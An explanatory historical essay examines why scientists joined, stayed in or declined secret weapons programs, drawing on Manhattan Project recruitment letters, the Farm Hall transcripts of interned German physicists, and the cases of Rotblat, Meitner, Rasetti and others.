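# Why researchers join, stay in, or refuse secret national technology programs

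## What is a secret national technology program, and how can we know why people joined one?

A secret national technology program is a state-directed effort to build a technology while keeping the program's purpose, methods or results from the public, and often from some of its own staff. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War. These programs need scientists and engineers, most of whom could do other work, so governments have had to attract, persuade or force them to join, and then keep them.

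Compartmentalization and security clearances do much to keep a program secret. Compartmentalization means that each worker learns only what their own task requires. *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*, a collection of workers' recollections from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, includes those of James Forde, a laboratory assistant at Columbia University who mostly cleaned glass tubes. He learned what the tubes were for from a newspaper headline about the bomb. A security clearance is a government's permission to see secret information, given after a background investigation and usually only to its own citizens. Army security officers opposed clearing J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, because he had friends and relatives in the Communist Party. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, overruled them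 in July 1943. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance, which ended his role as a government adviser.

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946 and employed, by some estimates, more than 600,000 people. The Soviet Union began a small bomb project in 1943, made it a crash program after Hiroshima and tested a bomb in August 1949. Its workforce numbered in the hundreds of thousands and included many prisoners. Much of the Soviet work went on in closed cities, which were fenced, left off public maps and open only to people with permits. The American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos (since 1943) and Livermore, California (since 1952) have each employed thousands of people, many for their whole careers. Between 1945 and 1986 some American scientists refused weapons work in peacetime, and in the mid-1980s thousands of them pledged to take no money from the Strategic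 Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defense program. At Google, thousands of employees objected in 2018 to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and the dispute over military AI resumed in 2026, this time about classified work.

### Motives, and how to tell them apart

Veterans of the Manhattan Project gave different reasons for joining. Jerry Saucier, a reactor operator at the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State, said that good wages were the only incentive. Dorothy Wilkinson had lost a brother at Pearl Harbor and went to the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, straight from high school. The physicist Robert Christy found the work more interesting than teaching twelve hours a week, and later went to Los Alamos because Oppenheimer, his former teacher, asked him to.

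Stating a reason costs nothing, so conduct is the better evidence. The usual candidates predict different conduct.

| Motive | What a person moved mainly by it should do |
|---|---|
| Fear of a rival | Leave, or try to, once the rival drops out |
| Patriotism | Take whatever war job the country offers, interesting or dull, and go home when the war ends |
| Curiosity | Follow the problem, and drift away when the work turns routine, whatever the state of the war |
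| Status | Join when eminent people join, and resent secrecy unless insiders' esteem makes up for lost publications |
| Pay and living conditions | Ask little about the purpose and move for a better offer |
| Coercion | Do what the overseers check, and leave when the threat lifts |
| Commitment by small steps | Stay after the first reason has gone, supply new reasons, and accept tasks they would have refused at the start |

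The tests work only when circumstances change enough that different motives would lead people to act differently. Fear of a German bomb and creeping commitment could both keep a scientist on the project, but the fear was no longer a reason to stay once Germany was out of the race. That is why historians have paid so much attention to Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left Los Alamos when he learned that Germany had dropped out. Curiosity and status are harder to tell apart. Glenn Seaborg, a chemist on the project, recruited people by telling them that the work was more important than the discovery of electricity, which appeals to both motives.

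Conduct also depends on a person's outside option, the best alternative open to them. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) mentions a young theorist, Paul Müller, whose work on Germany's wartime uranium project kept him out of the army for a time. The army conscripted him in late 1940 or 1941, and he had died by the spring of 1942. When the alternative to working on a project is being sent to the front, staying is very weak evidence of what someone thinks of the project.

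### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) named two choices open to people who object to what their organization does: leaving (exit) and staying to argue (voice). Loyalty holds them back from leaving, which gives their arguments a chance to work. When the people who care most about quality leave first, those who remain argue less effectively.

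Hirschman also argued that immigrants to the United States had given up so much to get there that they felt compelled to like it and put off admitting any doubts. Once they could no longer suppress the doubts, they demanded reform with unusual force. A scientist who has sat through a background investigation, moved a family to a fenced town and stopped publishing has also given up a lot to join. If the parallel holds, objections inside secret laboratories should come late. The parallel also suggests one way commitment by small steps might work, since each step adds to what the person has already given up.

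Silence inside a secret program is poor evidence of consent, because secrecy makes it hard to leave or object. People who leave cannot show a new employer what they did, have few recent papers, and must keep quiet about the old job for life. Those who stay may not know enough to object if their work is compartmentalized. If they do know enough, they can argue only with others who hold clearances, often including the officials who could revoke their own, and they commit a crime by going to the press. Leaving also loses most of its effect as a protest. A company that loses customers sees its revenue fall and looks for the cause, but a physicist who leaves a secret laboratory cannot say in public what was wrong with it.

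Some people could still leave without losing much. In *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, Gottstein (2016) recounts that German Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office, took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin in 1939. It told the director, Peter Debye, to become a German citizen or step down for the duration of the war. Debye, who was Dutch, went to the United States.

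### The kinds of evidence

Most of what we know about motives comes from memoirs and interviews by people who already knew how their program had turned out. Anyone who described after August 1945 how they joined the Manhattan Project did so with Hiroshima in mind. These accounts also come from people who lived long enough to be asked and were willing to talk, so few are from prisoners or people who left early.

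Archives hold what people wrote at the time, but governments open them late and only in part. The physicist Werner Heisenberg's 1939–40 report to the German army stayed classified until 1971. In ethnography, a researcher spends months or years among a laboratory's staff and hears them explain themselves while they still do the work. But the researcher meets only people who have made it through recruitment and training, and usually cannot follow them into secure areas. Surveys can reach people who would refuse to join, but most of their questions are about hypothetical jobs.

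The largest gap in the evidence concerns people who never joined. Someone who turned down a vague invitation in 1943 may not have known what they were refusing, and had no reason to write it down. Any collection of participants' stories therefore makes researchers seem more willing to join than they were.

People usually give their first account of an event years later, and nobody can observe how that account takes shape. In one case, hidden microphones recorded people as they formed their account.

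### Farm Hall, August 1945

Germany's uranium project began in September 1939, when Army Ordnance drafted Heisenberg and other physicists to find out whether nuclear fission had military uses. By 1942 they had concluded that a bomb would take years, and the government let them carry on with a small reactor. After Germany's defeat, the British held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, from July 1945 to January 1946 and secretly recorded their conversations.

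German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* reprints the British report on 6 and 7 August, which follows the conversations almost hour by hour. Before dinner on the 6th, the officer in charge told Otto Hahn, the chemist who had helped discover fission, that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb. Hahn said he felt personally responsible for the dead. The others did not believe the news until they heard the nine o'clock bulletin.

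Then they began to explain themselves, starting with the scale of the work. The chemist Paul Harteck said that Germany could never have spared 56,000 workmen, and Heisenberg said that in 1942 they would have lacked the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's younger colleague, then offered a different reason, that "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle." He said that if they had wanted Germany to win, they would have succeeded. Hahn replied that he did not believe it, but was thankful that they had failed.

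Weizsäcker did not stick to this. The same evening he also said that everyone had thought a bomb impossible during the war, that an earlier start might have produced one by the winter of 1944–45, and that the Allies would have smashed the factories anyway. Erich Bagge, who had worked on separating uranium isotopes, recalled a September 1939 meeting at which two senior physicists insisted that the thing must be done. Weizsäcker answered that half of those present had been against it. Bagge later said in private that Weizsäcker's claim was absurd, and that it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of all of them.

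The men had reasons to care which version prevailed. Walther Gerlach, the project's chief administrator, expected Germans to accuse them of sabotage, and he warned a colleague not to admit in front of the English that they should have tried harder. Heisenberg hoped to work with the British and Americans. If the men said they had worked on a peaceful reactor, and that wartime shortages had kept the project from becoming anything else, they would offend neither the Germans nor the Allies.

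That is roughly what they signed on 8 August. Heisenberg and Gerlach drafted the memorandum, which attributed the absence of a bomb to the technical means available in Germany and did not mention moral principle. But a moral explanation was already circulating. On 7 August Weizsäcker had said history would record that the Germans under Hitler produced a workable "engine", their word for a reactor, while the Americans and English produced "this ghastly weapon of war". The German reactor had never sustained a chain reaction. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), calls this process the "collective construction of a legend".

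Sceptics' preferred witness is Max von Laue, the one internee who had done no uranium research. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) quotes a 1959 letter in which Laue recalled his colleagues working out a *Lesart*, or version, of events at the table, with Weizsäcker leading. He wrote that he had not heard "any ethical point of view". Yet Laue had once passed on the revised story himself. In a letter to his son from Farm Hall, which Walker prints, he wrote that one reason Germany had no bomb was that basically none of them had wanted to put such a weapon into Hitler's hands.

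The internees kept revising their accounts for decades. In 1957 Bagge and Kurt Diebner, another internee, published extracts from Bagge's Farm Hall diary. *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Ryan Dahn, Physics Today, 2022) compares them with the original, in which Bagge complained that some of Germany's best physicists did not "lift a finger" to help isolate the uranium needed for a bomb. The published extracts suggest instead that nobody had thought seriously about building one. Weizsäcker told interviewers on 3 June 1993 that the transcripts confirmed everything he and his colleagues had said in public. Schäfer's *Plutoniumbombe und zivile Atomkraft* quotes him as also saying that day that he might somewhere have lied knowingly, or repressed things and lied without knowing it.

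### What historians make of the transcripts

The British and American governments released the transcripts in 1992. In *War on Heisenberg*, a review of the published text, the biologist Max Perutz thought they finally settled whether the Germans would not or could not build a bomb. But in 1993 Thomas Powers concluded that Heisenberg had killed the project from within, and in 1998 Paul Lawrence Rose concluded that Heisenberg would certainly have built a bomb if he had been able to.

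Much of the quarrel is about how Heisenberg calculated the size of a bomb when he explained it to Hahn on the night of 6 August. Each fission releases about two neutrons, so some 80 doublings would split the roughly 10²⁴ atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235. If a neutron travels about 6 centimeters between collisions and changes direction at random, 80 steps carry it about 6 × √80 ≈ 54 centimeters. A sphere of that radius weighs about 13 tons (Heisenberg said one ton), more than any bomber of the time could carry. The method is wrong because a chain reaction needs only enough uranium for neutrons to cause new fissions faster than they escape, which is a matter of kilograms.

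Bernstein and Cassidy think the mistake shows that Heisenberg had never worked the problem out, so he could not have withheld a bomb on principle because he did not know how to make one. Meyer and Schwarz reply that his 1939–40 report already contained the pieces of the right formula. They think the crude model was a simplification for a chemist, and point out that eight days later he lectured on a much better theory, with a critical radius of 6.2 centimeters. Gottstein, who worked for years in Heisenberg's institute, thinks Heisenberg had not wanted to know the figure. Reed (2025), in a review of *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, considers the dispute largely pointless because Germany could not have built a bomb regardless of what Heisenberg understood.

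Careful accounts of the German physicists' motives differ less than the quarrel suggests. Walker thinks that officials and scientists judged that no bomb could be ready in time to matter, and that the physicists did not conspire to prevent one. Bernstein and Cassidy likewise think the Germans had convinced themselves that a bomb was unfeasible. Even Gottstein, the most sympathetic to Heisenberg, says that cost and delay ended the bomb work, and that Heisenberg was relieved to escape a moral decision.

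Documents from before Hiroshima fit this reading better than Powers's or Rose's. In October 1941 Heisenberg wrote to a friend that large-scale destruction by atomic energy was, for the time being, imagination run wild. In 1940 Weizsäcker had suggested to the army that neptunium, an element that forms in reactors, could fuel a weapon, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal on principle, at least at that date. The transcripts are weaker evidence about the war years. The listeners wrote down only what interested them, and most of it survives only in English translation. The German government also never ordered a full-scale bomb program, so none of the ten had to accept or refuse one, and we cannot check what they said at Farm Hall against such a choice.

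## Why did scientists join the Manhattan Project, and who declined?

Between the summer of 1942 and the spring of 1943, dozens of physicists in the United States had to decide whether to help build an atomic bomb. Many negotiated by letter, so some of their reasons survive in documents written before anyone knew whether a bomb would work.

### How Oppenheimer recruited

Oppenheimer began with people he knew. In June 1942, as a Berkeley professor coordinating bomb research at several universities, he wanted theorists for a summer conference. Smith and Weiner (1980), in *Robert Oppenheimer*, a collection of his letters, show how he recruited Hans Bethe, a German-born theorist at Cornell. He asked John Van Vleck of Harvard to impress on Bethe "the magnitude of the job we have to do". Van Vleck met Bethe in an empty corner of Harvard Yard, got his consent and reported it by telegram in a prearranged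 code, something like "Brush your teeth". Almost everyone at the conference later joined Los Alamos, though Van Vleck did not.

By October Oppenheimer was calling for "absolutely unscrupulous recruiting of anyone we can lay hands on", but he still preferred people he had met. In November he explained why to James Conant, the president of Harvard, who helped run the government's war research. He said that the work needed experience in atomic physics, and that a small, isolated group needed "warmth and trust in personal relations", which he could count on only with men he had known before.

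Most of these men already had war jobs, many of them at the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which despite its name developed radar. Robert Wilson's group at Princeton was free because Ernest Lawrence had closed its project on separating uranium isotopes in favor of his own method. *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, by the historian Bob Seidel, quotes Wilson recalling "a research team without a problem". He says they joined Los Alamos together, "like a bunch of professional soldiers".

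Nobody had told Henry Smyth that scientists he supervised had been approached, and he complained to Conant. From then on, Conant cleared each approach with the scientist's department head or laboratory director before Oppenheimer made his case in person. If the scientist hesitated, Conant or General Groves wrote to tell him how important his sacrifice was to the war effort.

Oppenheimer could not tell recruits exactly what the work was, where they would live or how long they would stay. According to Smith and Weiner, he described a project that would end the war and later bring great benefits in peacetime. From late February 1943 he could also show people Groves and Conant's letter to Oppenheimer (1943), which set out his duties as director. Groves and Conant wrote that the laboratory would develop and make "an instrument of war" and that the President had given the work the highest priority.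 They did not mention uranium or an atomic bomb, though a nuclear physicist could probably guess that the work involved both.

He could say much more about daily life. In December 1942 Bethe and his wife, Rose, sent him a long list of questions, and he told them about the stoves, the hospital, the laundry and a cantina with beer. He planned to base senior scientists' pay on their university salaries and younger scientists' pay on MIT's scale. Physicists therefore had little financial reason to choose Los Alamos over radar work.

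The draft did not favor Los Alamos over radar, because Groves and Conant promised deferment on practically the same terms as other war research. Radar was also already useful. Robert Bacher, a Cornell physicist on leave at MIT, said many people there thought it crazy to move men from radar to "this fool's project", according to *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (Lamperti, 2012), an essay prompted by a biography of Oppenheimer.

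A few people could go on doing pure research. In May 1943 Oppenheimer told the theorist Wolfgang Pauli, then at Princeton, that it would be "a waste and an error" for him to do war work, because hardly anyone else could keep fundamental physics alive. He also suggested that Pauli publish papers under the names of physicists who had gone into secret work, so that the enemy would not notice that they had stopped publishing. Pauli replied that his funders were already reluctant to support pure science, and that he needed to publish under his own name to show them he was working.

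According to Seidel, Oppenheimer tried to recruit 33 physicists and got 15. The other 18 cannot all be counted as refusals. Oppenheimer had heard that Franz Kurie of Berkeley was "very anxious to come", but Lawrence would not release him. Army security officers also kept four of Oppenheimer's own students off the bomb project, although Oppenheimer or Lawrence wanted some of them.

### What moved the people who knew

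Refugees from fascism had the strongest reasons to fear a German bomb. The Nuclear Museum's *Scientific Exodus* (2014) recounts that a quarter of Germany's physicists lost their jobs after an April 1933 law forced "non-Aryan" academics out of their posts. Bethe learned of his dismissal from a student. He wrote to a senior colleague, Hans Geiger, for advice, and Geiger's reply expressed no regret.

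Refugee scientists feared a German bomb because they knew how good the physicists still in Germany were, and they and others who had studied there passed that fear on to Americans. Leona Marshall Libby, a physicist at Chicago and Hanford, says in the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* that "our leaders were terrified, and that terror fed to us". John Shacter, an Austrian-born chemical engineer at Oak Ridge, thought that whichever side got the bomb first would win the war, and he remembered working days and nights to beat the Germans.

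Joseph Rotblat had moved from Poland to England shortly before the German invasion, and his wife, who was too ill to travel, later died in the Holocaust. He found the idea of using his knowledge to make an atomic bomb abhorrent. But he convinced himself that the Allies needed the bomb so that they could threaten to retaliate if Hitler got one, and that they would never have to use it. He wrote this account long afterwards, but it is more credible than most because he left the project once Germany was no longer in the race to build a bomb.

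In *Robert Bacher's Interview*, recorded by the historian Martin Sherwin in 1983, Bacher said he had not thought a German bomb very likely. Radar sets recovered from German aircraft showed that the Germans were making fewer types of vacuum tube and using some for purposes that did not suit them. He reasoned that a country would do this only in an emergency, and that a bomb would take an enormous industrial effort. Bacher worried more about the war in the Pacific, and thought that most colleagues from Europe, except Bethe, saw the war as a European one. Speaking forty years later, he could not remember whether anyone had discussed the German bomb in this way at the time.

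A letter from February 1943 is better evidence of what people were saying at the time. Oppenheimer wrote it to persuade Isidor Rabi, a Columbia physicist and associate director of the MIT laboratory, to join. Rabi had called the bomb "the culmination of three centuries of physics", apparently as an objection. Oppenheimer replied that he saw it mainly as a wartime weapon, and that the Nazis left them no choice but to develop it. The German threat was therefore part of the case for joining well before Hiroshima. But Oppenheimer may have chosen the argument to suit Rabi, who saw the Nazis as personal enemies.

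Patriotism is harder to separate from other motives. Herman Snyder, who served at Oak Ridge in an Army unit of technically trained soldiers, said that young men like him were angry after Pearl Harbor and wanted to fight. Rabi told Bill Moyers, in the television profile *I. I. Rabi*, that the bomb's builders were mostly "good American citizens" who wanted to support their country and the President. Patriotism explains why a professor would leave the classroom for war work, but not why he would choose the bomb over radar, where he could serve his country just as well.

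The appeal of the physics may explain some of those choices. John Wheeler, the leading physicist at Hanford, compared choosing a site for the plant to being "Columbus deciding where you would go exploring". Rabi called the project "a real, real adventure" because its members were calculating the behavior of materials that, in his view, had not existed in nature, and were building a bomb from them. Wilson's team seems to have had more than one motive. Wilson had a pacifist Quaker background and, according to Lamperti, decided that the Allies needed the bomb first to deter Germany from using one. Yet when Wilson explained how the team joined, he described a group with spirit, skill and nothing to do.

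Eminent colleagues drew other scientists to the project. Norman Ramsey, a young physicist from Columbia, would come if Rabi did. Oppenheimer told Bethe in December 1942 that many others would want to join once the project had the men it had been promised. Two months later, Oppenheimer asked Rabi, who was not coming himself, to persuade Bethe and Bacher to come because they had influence over so many others. Robert Christy said that he, like most of Oppenheimer's students, would "more or less" have followed him to the ends of the earth.

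Someone who admired Oppenheimer could have followed him for the chance to work with him, or because they trusted his judgment that the work mattered. Dorothy McKibbin, for example, felt from her first meeting with him that whatever he was doing must be worthwhile, and she ran the laboratory's Santa Fe office throughout the war without learning exactly what the laboratory was for.

Most workers on the project accepted well-paid or patriotic jobs without knowing its purpose, so their reasons for joining don't show whether they would have agreed to build an atomic bomb. When Bill Wilcox asked at his job interview what he would be working on at Oak Ridge, he was told it was secret. Kattie Strickland, a Black woman who worked there as a janitor, earned more money than she had ever seen and felt rich, although segregation rules barred her from living with her husband, who also worked on the project.

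### The dispute over uniforms

Groves wanted the scientists at Los Alamos to become Army officers. Oppenheimer agreed and was willing to take a commission himself. On 30 January 1943 he met Rabi, Bacher and two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Luis Alvarez, in a New York hotel. Bacher asked who would have final authority over the laboratory, and recalled that "it took some time to get it out of him". The visitors were horrified to learn that it would be the Army.

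Rabi, with the others' support, set four conditions:

- The laboratory must be civilian. Otherwise it would have to follow orders on scientific questions, and a staff divided between officers and civilians would quarrel.
- The military could carry out security measures, but the laboratory must decide what they should be.
- The laboratory must be able to buy equipment through civilian channels as well as through the Army.
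- It must have high priority for the few people it urgently needed, starting with an experienced purchasing man.

Oppenheimer passed these demands on to Conant after trying and failing to persuade the men that military control would not threaten their independence. He warned that "the solidarity of physicists" was such that if the Army refused, the project would lose the MIT men, and others who had already agreed to come might reconsider. He then tried to move the project to the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency that ran most war research, but reported that he "did not get to first base".

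Groves and Conant offered a compromise. Los Alamos would be civilian during its experimental phase. Once large-scale and dangerous trials began, no earlier than January 1944, the scientific staff would be commissioned officers. Nobody already working there, however, would have to accept a commission. The director would decide what secrecy precautions were necessary, and the commanding officer's guards would enforce them.

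Bacher held out longer. In late April Oppenheimer offered him the job of directing experimental physics, a seat on the laboratory's governing board and considerable freedom to choose engineers. Oppenheimer also said he would let his own position "stand or fall" on whether engineering work on the weapon got under way soon. Bacher accepted in a letter that also served as his resignation, effective the day the Army took over. The Army never did, and as far as Bacher knew, Groves never mentioned the subject again.

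Groves also wanted strict compartmentalization inside the laboratory, but the scientists talked more freely. In April 1943 the theorist Robert Serber gave the staff a series of lectures on what was known about the bomb, including the physics of the explosion and the damage it would do. The laboratory gave new recruits a written version and held a colloquium for its scientific staff every Tuesday evening. Secrecy between sites remained strict. Los Alamos could not deal directly with some of the laboratories doing related work on guns, so Richard Tolman, a physicist advising Groves, kept its staff informed. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned within the first months because he disagreed with Groves's compartmentalization policy.

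The physicists had unusual bargaining power because few people could do the work, the government was in a hurry, and the men from MIT could return to a laboratory that badly wanted to keep them. They also made their demands together and before signing anything. The same objections would have carried less weight once they had moved to New Mexico. Even so, they did not get everything they asked for, and a formal plan for militarization remained. Rabi's conditions concerned how the physicists would work, not when or against whom the government might use the bomb. Groves had a practical reason to give way on working conditions, since he needed the laboratory to succeed.

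### Those who declined

Few scientists refused on principle, and popular accounts tend to overcount them. Brinkhof's *I Will Have Nothing to Do with a Bomb!* lists Rabi with Lise Meitner and Franco Rasetti among those who refused on moral grounds, but Rabi's case was more complicated.

Rabi turned down the job of Oppenheimer's deputy. Decades later he told Moyers that he "wasn't opposed to the project" but declined because "we could lose [the war] with insufficient radar". Lamperti reports other reasons Rabi gave: his wife did not want to go, the couple thought the move would be bad for their children, and he had disliked bombing since seeing pictures of the Japanese attack on Shanghai, because a bomb "falls on the just and the unjust".

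Rabi had felt this unease before Hiroshima. In the letter of February 1943, Oppenheimer acknowledged Rabi's "good personal reasons" and asked him to help only as far as his conscience allowed. Rabi still attended the planning conference at Los Alamos that April, served as a consultant, watched the first test and approved of the bombing of Hiroshima. He risked little by turning down the deputy's job because he already had a senior post in war work that he considered more urgent. Nobody could accuse him of shirking, and he kept his influence over the bomb project.

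Lise Meitner refused to join the project. She was an Austrian physicist of Jewish descent who had worked in Berlin until 1938, when she fled to Sweden. There she and her nephew, Otto Frisch, worked out that uranium nuclei were splitting. In 1943 she was invited to join Frisch and other British-based scientists at Los Alamos. She replied, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" (Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes*, citing Ruth Lewin Sime's biography). The National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project* dates the invitation to 1942, but 1943 fits better because the British group did not reinforce Los Alamos until about the start of 1944.

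*In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb* (Watkins, 2011) connects Meitner's refusal with the First World War, when she served as an X-ray technician and saw the wounded. She later wrote to a friend of the "inner fright" she felt when people forgot about other human beings and treated their deaths as a success. She was in her mid-sixties and living in a neutral country, and no Allied government could order her to do anything. Refusing meant staying in Sweden, where she faced prejudice as a woman in science, instead of working with her nephew and many of the best physicists of the time.

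Rasetti had more to fear from refusing, because he was an Italian citizen in wartime Canada and therefore an enemy alien. He had been Enrico Fermi's closest collaborator in Rome, where their group discovered that slow neutrons are much better than fast ones at causing nuclear reactions. In 1939 he left Italy for Laval University in Quebec. uniaktuell's *A nuclear explosion in the soul*, by the physicist Saverio Braccini, who has co-written a book about Rasetti, reports that he was approached in Montreal in September 1942. He was offered ideal working conditions, a very attractive salary and a prominent position in a secret project. A British-backed nuclear laboratory was being set up in the city, and its head, Hans von Halban, was short of specialists because many already worked for the Americans. Rasetti said that it was useless to insist and that his answer was final.

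There are two explanations for Rasetti's choice, his objection to war and his temperament. After the war he wrote that he was "so disgusted with the latest applications of physics" that he was thinking of giving it up for geology and biology. A former student, Larkin Kerwin, said that Rasetti was no ordinary pacifist but thought war was stupid and did not want to be involved in stupid things. Battimelli's *Franco Rasetti* gives more weight to temperament, portraying a born naturalist who liked to work alone, cheaply and without constraints. A large secret laboratory would not have suited such a man in any case. But Braccini writes that Rasetti also stopped his own neutron research at Laval, which a dislike of big laboratories would not explain.

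Refusing was easier for Rasetti because Laval employed him to teach and build up its physics department, and because he had another science to turn to. He had collected insects since childhood, and at Laval he took up trilobites, extinct sea creatures whose fossils he found in the region's rocks, and became one of the world's leading experts on them. Most nuclear physicists who gave up the bomb and related research would have had no second field in which to make a reputation.

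Watkins names two others who declined. Max Born, a German physicist of Jewish descent who had found a post at Edinburgh, wished for the destruction of the Nazi regime "with all my heart" but thought it detestable to pursue it by killing ordinary people. He refused to join the British bomb project and advised his colleague Klaus Fuchs to do the same. Fuchs joined anyway and became a Soviet spy. Leon Katz, a Canadian socialist, was working at Westinghouse in Pittsburgh to improve the accuracy of the US Navy's guns when he turned down an offer to work on the bomb.

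Experience of fascism made many refugees eager to build the bomb, but Born, Meitner and Rasetti, who had also left countries under fascist rule, declined to work on it.

None of the five needed the bomb project for a job. A graduate student of draft age would have been in a weaker position, because he could safely decline only if he had other work that kept him out of the Army. Even an eminent physicist found it easier to leave if he had another job to go to. Felix Bloch of Stanford came to Los Alamos at the start, soon resigned, and went to work on radar.

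## Why did almost everyone stay after Germany was out of the race?

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany had no serious bomb program, and on 8 May 1945 Germany surrendered. Work on the American bomb continued, and it sped up at Los Alamos. Anyone motivated mainly by fear of Germany should have left, or at least tried to.

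The test works better for the months after Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, when nobody could still believe in a German bomb. A physicist who stayed through the winter before may still have believed in one. Stan Norris, a biographer of General Groves, writes in a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, that Groves was not convinced Germany was out of the race until around the start of December 1944, and that he tried to limit who heard the news so that the scientists would keep working.

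Groves and his superiors had never made the work depend on Germany. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes the minutes of a May 1943 meeting where the project's military overseers discussed where to use the first bomb. Most favored a concentration of Japanese ships. In March 1945 the Under Secretary of War asked Groves whether anyone was hesitating to use the weapon. Groves said he had heard of no such thing, and that backing out would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work. The two men agreed that they would still need to go ahead after Germany's defeat ended the race.

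### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat reached Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British team and at first lodged with its leader, James Chadwick, where Groves sometimes came to dinner. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, Rotblat recalls Groves saying one evening that March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt that Groves was betraying an ally.

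Rotblat admitted that he might not have Groves's exact words. In his 1989 retelling, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, Groves calls this "one purpose" of the project, which is a weaker claim. Rotblat also said that he was too stunned to answer and that Chadwick let the remark pass.

Rotblat's conversations with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who expected a nuclear arms race between East and West, added to his unease. Even so, he stayed for about eight months after the dinner, and by his own account he left because of the news about Germany. He had begun to doubt the German threat when he saw how much money and labor the Americans needed, but he kept working in case the Germans had found a shortcut. In October 1944 Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat was sure of the date,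 but the historian Martin Sherwin, who interviewed him, questioned it because the Allied mission investigating German science found its direct evidence only later.

Rotblat told Chadwick that he wanted to leave. As a member of the British team he did not need Oppenheimer's permission, but he needed a release from the intelligence officers. Their chief at Los Alamos, Captain Peer de Silva, showed Chadwick a thick dossier in which Rotblat was accused of being a spy and of planning to return to England, fly to Poland and parachute into Soviet-held territory with the secrets of the bomb.

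Agents had followed Rotblat for months and had seen him meet a young woman in Santa Fe. He said she was in distress and he was trying to help. Chadwick had approved the visits, though they broke a security rule. The agents had also invented conversations, with dates and places, but Rotblat could show that he had been elsewhere. De Silva conceded that the dossier was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. According to a 2005 obituary note in The New York Review of Books by a writer who had corresponded with Rotblat, security officials threatened to arrest him if he did.

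Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on the cover story that Rotblat was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was partly true. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the train from Washington to New York, and he never got it back.

Brown (2025), his biographer, writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that the circumstances of Rotblat's departure were "far more complicated" than the 1985 article suggests, "but no less noble". Wellerstein reports Brown's argument that Rotblat was partly pushed out. Groves was quarreling with the British over French scientists on the project who wanted to go home and see their old chief, a Communist. Chadwick could ease the dispute by removing everyone who was not British, including Rotblat, who had refused to give up his Polish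 citizenship. Rotblat had warned his readers that he was leaving out personal matters, and that they were not unimportant.

The dates support Rotblat's account, if he remembered them correctly. Wellerstein places the French quarrel in December 1944, and Rotblat said that he asked to leave soon after his October talk with Chadwick. Brown is probably right, though, that the departure suited other people. Chadwick wanted him back in Liverpool to revive the physics department, so Rotblat had a good job to go to and a superior willing to help him, advantages that an American who walked out would not have had.

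In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. We cannot be certain of that, because Rotblat's official reason for leaving was his wife, and others who left on moral grounds may also have given personal reasons. But if there had been many, some would surely have said so in the decades after the war.

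### What the others said

Rotblat wondered why his colleagues did not leave too, and they gave him several reasons. Most often they were curious whether the calculations were right, and meant to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off political questions until peace came. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand alone would damage their careers. Rotblat thought that these people, who at least had a social conscience, were a minority, and that the majority "were not bothered by moral scruples" and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

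This is one man's account, written forty years after the event and only because an editor pressed him. He spent less than a year at Los Alamos. After he said he was leaving, he could not discuss the question, so he must have heard these reasons either before Germany's defeat or long after Hiroshima. We can believe that he met people with each motive, but his claim about the majority is much less reliable because he had no way of counting them.

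Staying to finish the war with Japan was also a coherent choice. Robert Bacher, for example, had worried more about the Pacific than about a German bomb from the start, so Germany's surrender gave him little reason to leave. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat said that many people who had wanted the bomb as a deterrent came to want it used when they learned how cruelly Japan treated its prisoners. He blamed the psychology of war, in which people abandon their moral values.

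The physicist Richard Feynman, who was in his twenties at Los Alamos, gave a different account in BBC Horizon's *Richard Feynman* (1981). He had joined because of the German danger, then worked very hard to make the project succeed, as people do once they have decided on something. When Germany was defeated, "not the singlest thought" crossed his mind that he should reconsider, and he called this failure to reconsider immoral. He could name no motive for staying. He had made his decision at Princeton, before he moved to Los Alamos. Nothing obliged him to make it again, and the work took up all his attention. His account also comes decades later, but it does him no credit, so he had little reason to invent it.

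Robert Wilson, who led the cyclotron group in which Rotblat had worked, did reconsider. He described this in 1982 in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*. Sometime between January and April 1945, he put up notices for a meeting on "The Impact of the Gadget" (the bomb). Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with the security officers. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer.

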